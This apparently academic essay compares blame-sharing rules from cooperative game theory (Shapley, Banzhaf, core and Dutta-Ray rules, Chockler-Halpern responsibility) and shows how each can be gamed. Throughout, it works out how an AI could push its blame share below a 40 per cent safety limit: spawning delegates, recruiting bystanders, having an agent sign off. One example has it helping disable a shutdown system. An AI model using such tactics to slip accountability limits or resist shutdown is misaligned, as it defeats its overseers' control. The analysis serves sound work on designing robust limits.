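Most economists who study this problem ask whether players gain by joining forces. *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value* (Besner, 2021) traces this interest to John Harsanyi, who observed that bargainers weaken their position relative to the others when they form a single unit. In simple bargaining, this happens under every symmetric solution with a fixed total. One explanation is that the bargainers exchange several "rights to talk" for one. The same effect helps agents that want a smaller share of blame. In the two-copy archive, two jointly needed delegates can merge and reduce their total blame from 2/3 to 1/2, so the Shapley value is not merge-proof either.

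Two agents complement each other to the extent that they add more together than the sum of what they add separately. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, finds that merging raises two agents' total payoff when other players reduce this complementarity, and lowers that payoff when others increase it. When the payoff is blame, splitting therefore reduces an agent's blame if outsiders make its delegates less complementary. In the last example, the two polluting delegates add about 7.9 more together than separately if B is absent, but only about 3.4 more if B is present. The difference is the dividend of −4.54.

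Segal's condition applies to all random-order values, including those that make some orders of arrival more likely than others. Changing the probabilities of the orders would therefore not solve the problem.

Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, studied two kinds of agreement in voting games, called proxy and association agreements. In a proxy agreement, one player receives the powers of both and the other becomes a null agent. Removing a null agent does not change anyone else's Shapley share, so under the Shapley value a proxy agreement amounts to a merger. Haller found weighted majority games in which such an agreement reduces the pair's total share, but proved that this cannot happen in a majority game where everyone has one vote, apart from trivial cases.

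Haller's second result means that an agent with two votes can reduce its share of the blame by splitting them. Suppose it takes three of five credentials to disable a shutdown system. An AI uses two credentials, and three accomplices use one each. The AI completes the required three if it arrives second or third among the four agents. All four positions are equally likely, so it carries 1/2 of the blame. If it passes one credential to a delegate, all five agents are interchangeable and the family carries 2/5. The plan now satisfies a limit of 40 per cent, although the delegates are neither redundant nor jointly needed.

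An association agreement lets each member use the resources of both. Haller found that it weakens the pair in one-vote majority games when the quorum is high enough. Delegates could use this to reduce their blame without merging. In the two-copy archive, two jointly needed delegates carry 2/3 of the blame. If each gives the other its access codes, they become redundant and carry 1/3. (Haller also shows that the total Banzhaf value of two players is immune to both kinds of agreement.)

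Derks and Tijs (2000), in *On merge properties of the Shapley value*, extend the question from pairs to any division of the players into groups, and look for games in which merging into those groups causes no loss. They report two classes of such games from telecommunications. These mergers attract players who share a gain, but culprits in the same games would have no reason to merge and might be able to reduce their blame by splitting up again.

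### Splits that make no difference

Besner identifies a case in which merging and splitting leave the Shapley value unchanged. Two players are disjointly productive if what one adds to a group never depends on whether the other is already in it, or equivalently, if every group containing both has a dividend of zero. If two such players merge, their combined share and everyone else's shares stay the same. The dividend test gives the same answer, because only groups containing at least two members of the family could change the total.

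Delegates can be disjointly productive even if each works closely with an outsider. Suppose two archives have two copies each. A wipes one copy of each archive, B wipes the other copy of each, and each archive lost counts as 1. A carries 1 of the total blame of 2. If A assigns one archive to each of two delegates, each carries 1/2, so the family share is still 1. But if both delegates can do A's part in both archives, they are redundant and the family share falls to 2/3. An AI can therefore keep its blame constant by giving its delegates separate harms, or reduce it by making each delegate able to do the other's part.

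Besner uses this neutrality to characterise the Shapley value. The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a fixed total that meets two conditions: an agent's share stays the same when a disjointly productive agent leaves, and merging two disjointly productive agents leaves everyone else's share unchanged.

The proof splits each agent into one delegate for every group it belongs to. With three agents, A belongs to four groups: A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three. A is therefore split into four delegates, as are B and C. Each dividend then belongs to a separate set of delegates with interchangeable roles. Besner shows that the conditions imply symmetry, so these delegates share the dividend equally. Merging the delegates back into the original agents gives the Shapley value.

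### Giving delegates smaller weights

The Shapley value counts every delegate as a full agent, which suggests reducing each delegate's weight in the calculation. A weighted Shapley value divides each dividend in proportion to weights that the judge supplies, as Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, set out:

φᵢ = Σ d(S) × wᵢ / w(S), summed over all groups S that contain i,

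where w(S) is the total weight of the group. Suppose A and B each have a weight of 1, and A splits into two delegates with a weight of 1/2 each. If the delegates are jointly needed, the weights solve the problem. In the two-copy archive, the only dividend belongs to all three agents, and the family has half their weight, so its share stays at 1/2. It also stays at 1/2 in the one-copy archive, where the delegates first receive 1 for the damage they could do together and then half of a dividend of −1.

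With redundant delegates, the weights make things worse. In the two-copy archive, A₁ and B have a dividend of 1, and A₁ has a third of their combined weight, so it receives 1/3. A₂ also receives 1/3 from its dividend with B. The family then takes half of the dividend of −1 for all three agents, so its share is

1/3 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

The unweighted Shapley value gives this family 1/3 of the blame. With three redundant family members of equal weight, the weighted rule gives the family only 1/20, while the unweighted rule gives it 1/4. In the one-copy archive, the weighted rule errs in the other direction and assigns 5/6 of the blame to two redundant delegates.

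| Family of two | Shapley value | Weights that add up |
|---|---|---|
| Two-copy archive, redundant | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Two-copy archive, jointly needed | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| One-copy archive, redundant | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| One-copy archive, jointly needed | 1/3 | 1/2 |

No other choice of fixed weights works for both kinds of delegate. When a group includes outsiders, A's family keeps A's old share of the group's dividend only if the weights of the family members in it add up to A's weight. If the group contains only one delegate, that delegate must therefore have A's full weight, and if it contains all of them, their weights must add up to A's. The Shapley value meets the first requirement and additive weights meet the second, but no fixed weights meet both if A's weight is positive.

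The proportional Shapley value weights agents by their stand-alone harms, so the judge does not have to supply any weights. Béal and colleagues illustrate its appeal with peasants who farm their land together. The rule divides the harvest in proportion to the land each peasant owns, so the weights change if one buys part of another's field. If the weights were fixed in advance, the judge would have to notice the sale and correct them.

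But stand-alone harm has the weaknesses described earlier when an agent splits. In the one-copy archive, redundant delegates each have the same weight as B, so the rule gives the same shares as the ordinary Shapley value. The rule gives no answer if any agent's stand-alone harm is zero, so it can't be used for jointly needed delegates or any version of the two-copy archive.

### The conflict between the axioms

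The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies Friedenberg and Halpern's three axioms of efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Under this rule, adding a single redundant delegate in the two-copy archive lowers the family's share of the blame, so no rule can satisfy all three axioms and also be split-proof. This holds whether or not creating a delegate counts as an action, because both delegates take part in the destruction themselves.

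Giving up symmetry and strong monotonicity does not make neutrality possible. In *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, Cho and Ju (2016) study agreements that give each member access to all members' resources. This makes the members redundant, as if they had merged and then split into redundant delegates. A neutral rule would leave the members' combined share unchanged. Cho and Ju prove that if there are at least three agents and any group can make such an agreement, no rule can be neutral while also keeping the total across all agents fixed and assigning nothing to null agents.

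A case with three agents shows why. Suppose a harm needs A, B and C, and A and B agree to share their resources. The harm now needs C and either A or B. The same situation would arise if the harm had originally needed only A and C, with B as a null agent, and A and B had made the same agreement. In that case, A would have carried 1/2 before the agreement and B nothing. If the agreement never changes their total, A and B must also carry 1/2 between them when the harm needs all three. The same reasoning applies to every pair. The three pairs add up to 3/2 and count each agent twice, so the total blame is only 3/4 instead of 1. (This version uses anonymity to get the 1/2, but Cho and Ju derive it without that assumption.)

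They also consider exclusive agreements, under which no member can act unless all the others do. These turn the members into jointly needed agents. Van den Brink proved in 2012 that the same conflict arises for them.

The conflict over shared resources can disappear if only some agents can make agreements. Cho and Ju link each pair of agents that can collude, and allow a group to collude only if links within the group connect all its members. A neutral rule exists exactly when the links form a tree, with a single path between any two agents. One such rule picks an agent as the root and assigns each agent the harm that it and everyone beyond it could cause together, minus the harm that each branch beyond it could cause separately. In the two-copy archive, the root gets all the blame and the other agent gets none, so the rule is not anonymous. No neutral rule exists once three agents can all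 collude with one another, which software agents can do whenever they have a common channel.

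## Rules that resist splitting but reward merging

The impossibility result for shared resources assumes that null agents carry no blame. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that even if these bystanders can carry some blame, no anonymous rule that keeps the total fixed is neutral.

When a harm needs three agents, two of them can lower their total share of the blame from 2/3 to 1/2 by merging. No agent in this example can do any harm without the others, but the conflict also arises when agents can do harm alone. In Knudsen and Østerdal's proof, every agent does some harm alone, and all the harm functions are convex, meaning that the agents' actions reinforce one another.

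### The three-agent proof

We can restate their numbers as deleted files. Agents 1 and 2 each delete one file alone. Together they also destroy two files that have two copies each, with each agent deleting one copy of each file. Agent 3 deletes two files alone. This gives v(1) = v(2) = 1, v(3) = 2, v(1,2) = 4, v(1,3) = v(2,3) = 3 and a total of 6.

Suppose a neutral rule exists and agents 1 and 2 merge. The merged agent can delete four files alone, and agent 3 can delete two. The same two-agent case arises if three agents can delete two files each and two of them merge. Before they merge, anonymity gives each of the three agents 2 units of blame, so the merged pair must carry 4 and the remaining agent 2. Agent 3 therefore also carries 2 in the original case, and agents 1 and 2 divide the other 4 equally.

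If agents 2 and 3 merge instead, neutrality gives the merged agent their combined blame of 4 and leaves agent 1 with 2. The merged agent can delete three files alone, agent 1 can delete one, and together they destroy two more. The same case also arises from four agents who delete one file each, with two more files destroyed only if all four act. Anonymity gives each of them 6/4 = 1.5. If three of them merge, neutrality gives the merged agent 4.5 and leaves the fourth with 1.5. The unmerged agent would have to carry both 2 and 1.5 in the same case, so no neutral rule exists.

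Before each merger, the Shapley value gives the expected shares of 2 each among the three agents and 1.5 each among the four. In the final two-agent case it assigns 4 and 2, so three of the four agents can lower their total from 4.5 to 4 by merging.

### Why the proportional rule is no counterexample

The proportional rule is neutral because it uses weights, which add up when two agents merge. These weights don't measure what the two agents could destroy only by acting together.

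A harm function does contain this information, and a merger changes where it appears. When agents 1 and 2 merge, the two files they could destroy only together become files that one agent can destroy alone. If a judge weights agents by stand-alone harm, the pair's combined weight rises from 1 + 1 = 2 to 4. Agent 3's weight stays at 2, so its share of the blame falls from 3 of 6 to 2 of 6.

The judge could restore neutrality by recording the merged agent's weight as 2. But in the case where three agents delete two files each, a merged pair would need a weight of 4, even though the harm function is the same in both cases. A neutral proportional rule therefore needs weights based on something other than the harm function, such as the number of files each agent deleted.

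### Choosing from the core

A core rule never assigns a group less blame than the harm it could cause alone, but for some harms no division of blame meets this condition, so the core is empty. Knudsen and Østerdal therefore consider balanced harm functions, those with a non-empty core. They prove that on this class no anonymous core rule is either split-proof or merge-proof.

Their counterexample to split-proofness is the two-copy archive with redundant delegates. Before A splits, anonymity gives A and B 1/2 each. After the split, A₁ and B could have destroyed the archive without A₂, so the core requires those two to carry all the blame and A₂ to carry none. By the same argument, A₁ carries none. B therefore carries all the blame, and the family share drops from 1/2 to 0. Under the Shapley value, it drops only to 1/3.

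The same happens with other harms. In the core, no agent gets more blame than the harm it could have prevented by itself, and an agent with an exact copy could have prevented none. Adding one redundant delegate therefore removes all of the family's blame whenever the core is non-empty after the split.

This result makes sense for gains, because two suppliers of the same part compete for one buyer, who can bargain their prices down until they earn nothing. Culprits don't compete in this way for a smaller share of blame. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, argue that core rules guard against groups that break away, while the Shapley value guards against certain manipulations by groups that stay. Culprits can't break away, so a blame rule has little need for the core's protection.

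A slightly simplified version of Knudsen and Østerdal's other example shows that merging can also reduce blame. Any two of agents 1, 2 and 3 can delete two files, agent 4 can delete two others alone, and deleting a fifth file takes all four agents. In the core, each pair among the first three must carry at least 2, and so must agent 4. Since the total is 5, the only such division is 1, 1, 1 and 2. If the first three merge, two interchangeable agents remain and each carries 2.5, so the three have lowered their total from 3 to 2.5.

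Agents may not have to merge to lower their combined share. *Forming and dissolving partnerships in cooperative game situations* (Platz and Østerdal, 2010) studies partnerships, exclusive agreements that keep the number of agents the same but allow no member to act unless all the others do. In the paper's version of the example, three agents that must all act replace agent 4. Under any anonymous core rule, the first three agents then carry 3 in total without a partnership and 2.5 with one.

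The conflict can disappear when harms or costs have a special structure. *Merge-Proofness and Cost Solidarity in Shortest Path Games* (2025) studies agents that ship goods through a network in which each link's cost is proportional to its traffic. A cost-sharing rule is in the core if no group pays more than it would alone. The only merge-proof rule in the core charges each agent the cost of its own shortest path.

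### Equal division

Resisting only splitting is much easier than resisting both splitting and merging. Equal division among all agents resists splitting for every harm function, but it violates strong monotonicity. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, anonymity and a fixed total.

Equal division also makes the design of the delegates irrelevant. An AI can turn a family of redundant delegates into jointly needed ones without changing the harm caused by any group that contains all of the family or none of it. Basteck and Huettner prove that with a fixed set of three or more agents, equal division is the only anonymous rule with a fixed total under which no group can gain from such changes.

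Platz and Østerdal show that partnerships alone are enough to single out equal division. Suppose a rule never changes a group's total when the group forms a partnership, and that it gives A less than 1/3 of the blame in some case with three agents. The proof uses three partnerships, each added to the ones before:

1. B and C form a partnership, which makes them interchangeable. Their total stays the same, so each now carries more than 1/3 and A still carries less.
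2. A and B form a partnership. C still carries more than 1/3, so A and B, now interchangeable, each carry less.
3. B and C form another partnership, which leaves A's share below 1/3. But the harm now needs all three agents, so anonymity requires equal shares, a contradiction.

Equal division blames bystanders, such as the agent that only reads the archive's log, and this gives an AI another way to dilute its share. If eight uninvolved agents join the AI and its accomplice on the judge's list, the AI carries 10 per cent of the blame. Splitting would raise its family share, but adding agents from outside the family to the list lowers it.

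### Leaving out the null agents

A natural correction divides the blame equally among the agents that are not null. The log reader then gets no blame, and A and B get 1/2 each. If A splits into two delegates, both count whether they are redundant or jointly needed, so their combined share rises to 2/3.

The rule resists splitting because when an agent that is not null splits, at least one of its delegates is also not null. If A is not null, the harm caused by some group of outsiders changes when A joins it. Adding all of A's delegates to that group one at a time changes the harm by the same total amount, so at least one delegate must change it on joining. If m outsiders are not null, A carried 1/(m + 1) of the blame before the split. A family with r delegates that are not null carries r/(m + r), which is at least as much.

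This proof assumes that m stays the same. A split can't lower m, because every group in which an outsider made a difference still exists afterward, but it can raise m. Suppose A unlocks an archive and wipes it, while C sends a wipe command that works only if the archive is unlocked. C is null because A can do everything alone, so A carries all the blame. If A unlocks the archive and leaves the wiping to a delegate, A and C can destroy it without the delegate. C is no longer null, and the family share falls from 1 to 2/3.

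The rule is therefore not split-proof for every harm and every split, but it resists splits into purely redundant or purely jointly needed delegates. A group with only some of the delegates causes the same harm as it would have with A if they are redundant, or without A if they are jointly needed, and C makes no difference in either case. The rule also resists every split that leaves the harm function convex, because an agent then adds least when it arrives first and most when it arrives last. The split changes neither amount for C, so if both were zero before, C still adds nothing to any group.

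Platz and Østerdal prove that under this rule no group can lower its total blame by forming a partnership, provided that an extra agent never reduces the harm. But a group can lower its total by dissolving a partnership. Suppose B can act only with D's approval, and the harm also needs C. Each of the three carries 1/3 of the blame. If D gives up its veto, D becomes null and the harm needs only B and C, who carry 1/2 each. The total for B and D falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This calculation uses only anonymity, the fixed total and the requirement that null agents carry nothing, so no rule with those properties can prevent this.

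B itself, however, gets less of the blame when it needs D's approval, with a share of 1/3 instead of 1/2. An AI judged by its own share would therefore have an incentive to get an uninvolved agent to sign off on its harmful actions.

### The most equal division in the core

Equal division ignores how much harm each agent does. When actions reinforce one another, making the harm function convex, the Dutta-Ray rule takes some account of each agent's harm and is still split-proof. The rule, from *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints* (Dutta and Ray, 1989), then chooses the most equal division in the core.

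One division of a total is more equal than another if its smallest share is at least as large, its two smallest shares add up to at least as much, and so on, and at least one of these amounts is strictly larger. Many pairs of divisions can't be ranked this way, but Dutta and Ray proved that the core of a convex function contains a most equal division, which is more equal than every other division in the core.

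*Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games* (Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter, 2021) gives a procedure for finding the Dutta-Ray solution. The first step is to find the group with the most harm per member, v(S)/|S|, taking the largest such group if there is a tie. Each member of that group carries that average. The same step is then repeated among the remaining agents, with each group's harm now measured as the extra harm when it joins the agents who already have a share.

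In the car example, after subtracting the unavoidable risk, the harm per member is 0.48 for car 1 alone, 0.08 for car 2 alone and 0.44 for the pair, which makes 0.88 in total for the pair. Car 1 therefore carries 0.48, and car 2 carries the remaining 0.40. An equal division would give each car 0.44, which is less than the 0.48 that car 1 could cause by itself.

Suppose two delegates take over car 1, and either of them can apply the brakes. Car 1 keeps going only if both fail to brake, so they are jointly needed. The harm per member is 0.24 for the two delegates and 0.88/3, or about 0.293, for all three agents. Each agent carries 0.293. The delegates' combined share is 0.587, up from car 1's 0.48 before the split, and car 2's share falls from 0.40 to 0.293.

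Knudsen and Østerdal prove that the Dutta-Ray rule is split-proof, in the blame sense, as long as the harm function remains convex. In outline, suppose a family carried less blame after a split than the original agent did before. Then some outsider that carries more than the whole family must have taken on part of the difference. Each delegate carries no more than the family does, so moving a little blame from that outsider to a delegate would make the division more equal. The rule would already have made such a move unless every one broke some group's minimum, and they show that the minimums can't block every such move when the function is convex. They conjecture that no other core rule is split-proof in this sense.

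Splitting into redundant delegates makes the function non-convex. In the two-copy archive, A₂ adds 1 when it joins B alone but nothing when it joins B and A₁. A merger always leaves a convex function convex, but a split may not, and the AI chooses which kind of split to make.

Dutta and Ray use this function to show that their solution doesn't always exist. For functions that are not convex, they let a group reject a division only if it prefers the most equal division it could reach on its own. If we treat the blame as gains, B and either delegate could leave and take 1/2 each, so B must receive more than 1/2 to stay. For any amount above 1/2, a slightly smaller amount that is still above 1/2 gives a more equal division, so no division is the most equal. *On the Set of Lorenz-Maximal Imputations in the Core* (Hougaard, Peleg and Thorlund-Petersen, 1999) extends the idea to all balanced functions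 by taking the most equal divisions within the core. But here the core contains only the division that puts all the blame on B, so the family again bears no blame.

The Dutta-Ray rule doesn't resist partnerships, even for convex functions. Platz and Østerdal give an example in which A can cause a harm of 1 alone, and a further harm of 1 requires A, B and C together. The rule assigns 1 to A and 1/2 each to B and C. If A and B agree that neither will act without the other, A can no longer cause any harm alone, and the rule assigns 2/3 to each of the three agents. The total for A and B falls from 3/2 to 4/3, while C's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

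### What these rules cost

In the pollution example, where A releases 9 units, B releases 16 and the harm is 125, the rules divide the blame as follows:

| Rule | A (9 units) | B (16 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division, with or without null agents | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Dutta-Ray | 61 | 64 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 45 | 80 |
| Shapley | 44 | 81 |

The Dutta-Ray rule is nearly as even as equal division here because B alone could cause only 64 of the 125. It does much better when the harms are separate. If A deletes 99 files and B deletes one, the only division in the core is 99 and 1, whereas equal division gives each agent 50.

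Equal division among non-null agents thus assigns a trivial contributor as much blame as a major one, so an agent can reduce its own share by recruiting trivial contributors. An AI that deletes 98 files and persuades two independent agents to delete one each carries a third of the blame, which satisfies a 40 per cent limit. The rule's being split-proof does not prevent this, because the recruits are not the AI's delegates.

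The Dutta-Ray rule has a milder form of this problem. Calleja and colleagues show that if only the harm caused by all the agents together increases, the extra blame goes first to the agents who bear the least. If the total in the car example rose from 0.88 to 0.96, car 2 would bear the whole increase and car 1 would stay at 0.48.

All these rules can also lower outsiders' shares when a culprit splits. An AI bound by a 40 per cent limit could therefore join a plan with an agent that has no such limit and rely on it to create delegates. Under equal division, two delegates would lower the AI's family share to 25 per cent, because neither belongs to the AI's family.

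### When merging is the smaller danger

The gains from merging can be large. If ten agents are all needed for a harm and nine of them merge, their combined share of the blame falls from 90 to 50 per cent under every anonymous rule that keeps total blame fixed.

When an AI merges with its own delegates, it only undoes the split. Under a split-proof rule, an AI and its delegates cannot reorganise to bring their combined share of blame below what the original agent would bear acting alone. If a designer set a limit with that share in mind, merging back into one agent does not weaken the limit.

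Merging reduces the combined blame of the agents involved only if they were independent to begin with, and even then an agent judged by its own share may not want to merge. If agents A, B and C each carry 1/3 of the blame, all are within a 40 per cent limit. If A takes over B's part, A carries 1/2 and breaks the limit, although the total for A and B has fallen from 2/3. Mergers therefore tend to break limits on individual shares, whereas splitting is a way around them. Splitting is the more pressing problem for AI systems that can easily copy themselves and are each held to a limit.

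The reward for merging matters more when one party answers for several independent AIs. A developer that pays a penalty based on their combined share of the blame would prefer to run two of them as one, because this shifts some of their blame onto a third party. If the designer relies on one agent to check another's work, merging them also removes that check.

A designer who worries more about merging than splitting can choose a rule with the opposite bias, at least for some harms. Knudsen and Østerdal construct an anonymous core rule that is merge-proof for blame when the harm function is convex and every agent does some harm alone. It orders the agents by how much harm each could have prevented, smallest first, and blames each for the harm it adds to that of the agents before it, averaging over the possible orders when agents tie. Suppose A can delete two files alone, B can delete one,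 and together they can also delete a fourth. B comes first and gets 1 unit of blame, and A gets 3. If A splits into two agents that can each delete one file, and deleting the fourth now takes all three agents, they all tie and get 4/3 each. The combined blame of A's two agents is about 2.67, down from 3 before the split.

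## Blame that need not sum to a fixed total

Almost every rule discussed so far divides a fixed total of blame. Under such a rule, an agent can always lower its own share by creating delegates whose roles are interchangeable with its own, and if the agent and its delegates together receive less blame, outsiders receive more. A rule that scores each agent separately might avoid both problems, and some philosophers think blame works that way.

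### The dispute over a fixed total

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick wrote that responsibility "is not a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". He was discussing people who persuade others to do wrong, and he rejected the view that the person persuaded deserves the full punishment, leaving none for the persuader, because he could have refused. If two people murder a third, each may receive the same sentence as a lone murderer. An AI that instructs delegates is in the persuader's position, so on Nozick's view their blame does not reduce its own.

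A fixed total also makes an agent's blame depend on things that seem unrelated to its conduct. Suppose that in the two-copy archive a faulty disk, not B, destroys the second copy. A is then the only agent involved and gets all the blame. If B wipes the second copy, A gets half the blame, although A did the same thing in both cases. A defender of the fixed total can reply that part of the loss is due to the disk, and that only the rest should be divided among agents. But the judge then needs a theory of how much to assign to the disk before dividing anything.

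Without a fixed total, we still have to decide how much blame each agent should carry. In the one-copy archive, each agent's corruption was enough to cause the loss whatever the other did, which suggests full blame for each, or 2 in total. In the two-copy archive, A's corruption was not enough by itself, so A might reasonably carry less than full blame. But A could have saved the data in the two-copy archive and could not have saved it in the one-copy archive, which suggests that A should carry more blame in the two-copy case. The measures below differ on this point, and an AI can exploit either answer.

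Cooper's stew argument goes further than Nozick's. If a group's blame has no definite parts, then the shares assigned by any rule measure nothing about the members, whether or not they add up to a fixed total. A judge who accepts this can still blame an AI and its delegates as a unit. But if an outsider was also involved, the judge cannot say how much of the blame belongs to that unit.

The best argument for a fixed total comes from compensation. If an archive was worth 100 and its owner collects 100 from each of two culprits, the owner profits from the loss. Nozick treats compensation differently from punishment, and says that an offender would suffer an injustice if several people each exacted full compensation. A fixed total requires deciding how much each culprit pays. Vallentyne's *Brute Luck and Responsibility* bases partial responsibility for an outcome on partial causal contribution,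 which could determine the shares.

This argument doesn't extend to a safety limit on an AI, because that requires a score for the AI but no sum over all the agents. A fixed total has one other use, which is to stop a rule from being lenient towards everyone. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a rule that never blames anybody meets every requirement on their initial list except the fixed total.

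### The Banzhaf value

The Shapley value averages the harm an agent adds over all orders of arrival. The Banzhaf value, which originated as a measure of voting power, averages it over all groups of other agents:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. We can imagine tossing a fair coin for each of the other agents to decide whether it belongs to the group, and then measuring how much harm i adds on average.

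With two agents, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same, so A and B carry 1/2 each in both archives. With three or more, the Banzhaf values may not add up to the total harm. If a harm needs all three agents, each adds something only when both of the others are in the group, which has probability 1/4, so each carries 1/4 and the total blame is 3/4. If any two of the three are enough, each adds something only when exactly one of the others is in the group, so each carries 1/2 and the total is 3/2.

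*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) bases its account of the value on mergers. When two agents merge, the new agent's value is the sum of their old values, a property now called 2-efficiency. According to Han and colleagues, the Banzhaf value is the only rule that combines 2-efficiency with anonymity, no blame for null agents, and linearity (the same condition as Sprumont's additivity). *Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) gives characterisations that don't assume anonymity. The lecture notes *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* define a weaker condition, under which the merged agent's value is at least the sum of the two. For blame, this means that no pair can lower its total by merging.

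Dividends show why the pair's total never changes. An agent completes a group of t agents only if the coin tosses include the other t − 1, so each member receives d/2ᵗ⁻¹ of the group's dividend d. Two members together receive d/2ᵗ⁻². If they merge, the group has t − 1 members, so the merged agent also receives d/2ᵗ⁻². Groups that contain only one of the two keep their size, so their dividends contribute the same amount. This argument works for every harm function, whereas the Shapley value is neutral only when the relevant dividends cancel or are zero.

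An AI that creates one delegate therefore can't change its family's total share. Suppose A splits into two agents in the two-copy archive. If the agents are redundant, each adds harm only when B is in the group and the other agent is not. If both agents are needed, each adds harm only when B and the other agent are both in the group. Either way, the probability is 1/4 for each agent, so the family's total stays at 1/2, although A's own share has halved.

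### Families of three or more

The protection disappears when the family grows. With redundant delegates in the two-copy archive, the values are:

| Size of A's family | Each member | Family | B | Total blame | Family's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 40% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 7/8 | 5/4 | 30% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 15/16 | 19/16 | 21% |

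A family of k carries k/2ᵏ. Two delegates are enough to bring it below a limit of 0.4.

This does not contradict Lehrer's property, even though A can become three agents through two successive two-way splits. When A splits into A₁ and A₂, each has a value of 1/4. When A₂ then splits into A₂ and A₃, each of these has a value of 1/8, and together they equal A₂'s previous 1/4. Lehrer's property therefore holds at both steps. But the second split also lowers A₁'s value from 1/4 to 1/8, because A₁ now matters only if two other delegates are absent. The property preserves only the combined value of the two agents produced by a split, not the value of any other agent, including A's other delegates.

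The same reduction applies to every harm function. A redundant delegate adds what A would have added only if the other k − 1 family members are all absent, and a jointly needed delegate does so only if they are all present. Each case has probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so a family of k carries k/2ᵏ⁻¹ times A's original value. For example, if A destroyed an archive alone, causing a loss of 1, a family of ten would carry about 0.02 of that loss, and the rest would be assigned to nobody.

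Mixed designs can raise the splitter's total blame. Suppose A's family has three members and any two of them are enough to wipe A's copy. Each member then adds harm when B and exactly one relative are in the group. Each member's blame is 1/4, so the family's total rises from 1/2 to 3/4. An AI that wants to lower its blame can easily avoid this design by making all its delegates redundant or all of them necessary.

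Rescaling the Banzhaf value so that the shares add up to the whole harm removes even its protection against a single delegate. When the delegates are redundant, A's split raises B's value from 1/2 to 3/4, so the family's unchanged 1/2 becomes a smaller part of a larger total (see the last column of the table). When the delegates are jointly needed, all the agents are interchangeable, so rescaling gives a family of two 2/3 of the blame.

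The Banzhaf value does not keep every family's total constant, and no other anonymous rule can unless it assigns no blame to a sole culprit. Suppose three agents must all act to cause a harm, and each carries x. If two of them merge, neutrality gives the merged agent 2x. The merged agent and the third agent are now interchangeable, so anonymity gives the third agent 2x as well. If these two then merge, the sole remaining culprit carries 4x. But if all three had merged at once, neutrality would have given that culprit 3x. Both can be true only if x is zero, in which case an agent that causes the harm alone carries no blame. This argument does not assume that blame sums to a fixed total, so dropping that requirement does not make neutrality possible.

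### Why protection against paid copies is a weakness for blame

Han and colleagues recommend the Banzhaf value for paying data sellers because sellers cannot earn more under it by copying their data. In their example of the seller whose contribution falls from 3 to 1 as the group grows, the seller's Banzhaf total is 2 with no copies, 2 with one copy, 1.5 with two and 1 with three. They also simulated a choice of sites for new facilities, with ten sites and ten customers, and copied one site up to 50 times. The copied site's Banzhaf total did not change with the first copy and then fell towards zero as more were added, while its Shapley total kept rising.

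A buyer of data has no reason to object when a seller loses money by copying, but a judge has reason to object when a culprit loses blame that way. The other payment rules in the paper have the same defect. One pays each seller only for what it adds to everyone else's data, so a single copy cuts the seller's total to zero, just as one redundant delegate defeats the but-for test. Another, the Robust Shapley value, gives less weight to small groups, and in the same example it pays the seller 1.5 before copying and 1.33 after one copy.

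Their main theorem makes the opposition precise for submodular functions, where an agent adds less to larger groups. Copying never raises a seller's total exactly when, for every size p, copying doesn't increase the combined weight on groups of up to p outsiders. A seller adds most to small groups, so more weight there would earn it more money. To stop culprits from gaining by adding redundant delegates, a blame rule needs the reverse condition, that copying never lowers this combined weight. The Shapley value meets that condition, but as the two-copy archive showed, this helps only with harms that duplicate one another.

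### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is calculated separately for each agent, so the degrees need not sum to a fixed total. In its simplest form, an agent's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on what the agent does. If a motion passes by 5 votes to 4, each vote in favour was decisive and has a degree of 1. If it passes by 9 to 0, four of the other votes must change before a given vote is decisive, so the degree is 1/5. Having more voters does not by itself dilute responsibility on this measure, since each of the 100 voters on the winning side of a 100 to 99 vote also has a degree of 1.

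The measure is diluted by redundancy, however, and an AI can create redundancy at will. The degrees in the two archives, when A acts through a family of k, are:

| | Two-copy archive | One-copy archive |
|---|---|---|
| A before splitting | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each of k redundant members | 1/k | 1/(k + 1) |
| Each of k jointly needed members | 1 | 1/2 |

In the two-copy archive, the loss depends on a redundant delegate only after the other k − 1 have held back. Setting k = 3 is enough to lower the AI's own degree to 1/3, below a limit of 0.4. B's degree remains 1, so the AI gets below the limit without shifting any blame to its accomplice. Jointly needed delegates would not help the AI, because each could have prevented the loss alone.

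The family's total is much harder to dilute. Three redundant agents with a degree of 1/3 each still have a total of 1, and three jointly needed agents have a total of 3. For an all-or-nothing harm in which every delegate acts, splitting never lowers the total. If A's degree was 1/(N + 1) before the split, then N changes to outsiders' actions made the harm depend on A. After the split, the same N changes let the family avert the harm by holding back. Some set of t members can then avert it, but only if all t hold back. The harm depends on each of them once the other t − 1 hold back, so each has a degree of at least 1/(N + t). Their total is at least t/(N + t), which is never less than 1/(N + 1).

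This proof covers only delegates that act. A delegate that waits in reserve, like the one with the assassin's second dose, can lower the original's degree even though its own degree is zero. The judge must also know who belongs to the family, since each redundant delegate looks only slightly responsible on its own.

A judge could instead ask whether each agent's action was enough to cause the harm, and hold an agent partly responsible if its action was enough only when combined with others. Redundant delegates would then no longer reduce the AI's own blame, because each of them did enough to destroy A's copy. But an AI that would otherwise be the sole culprit could split the work among k delegates that are all needed, so that each contributes only part of what causes the harm. If the contributions are equal and the judge scores each at 1/k, the AI's own blame falls just as it does with redundant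 delegates under Chockler and Halpern's measure.

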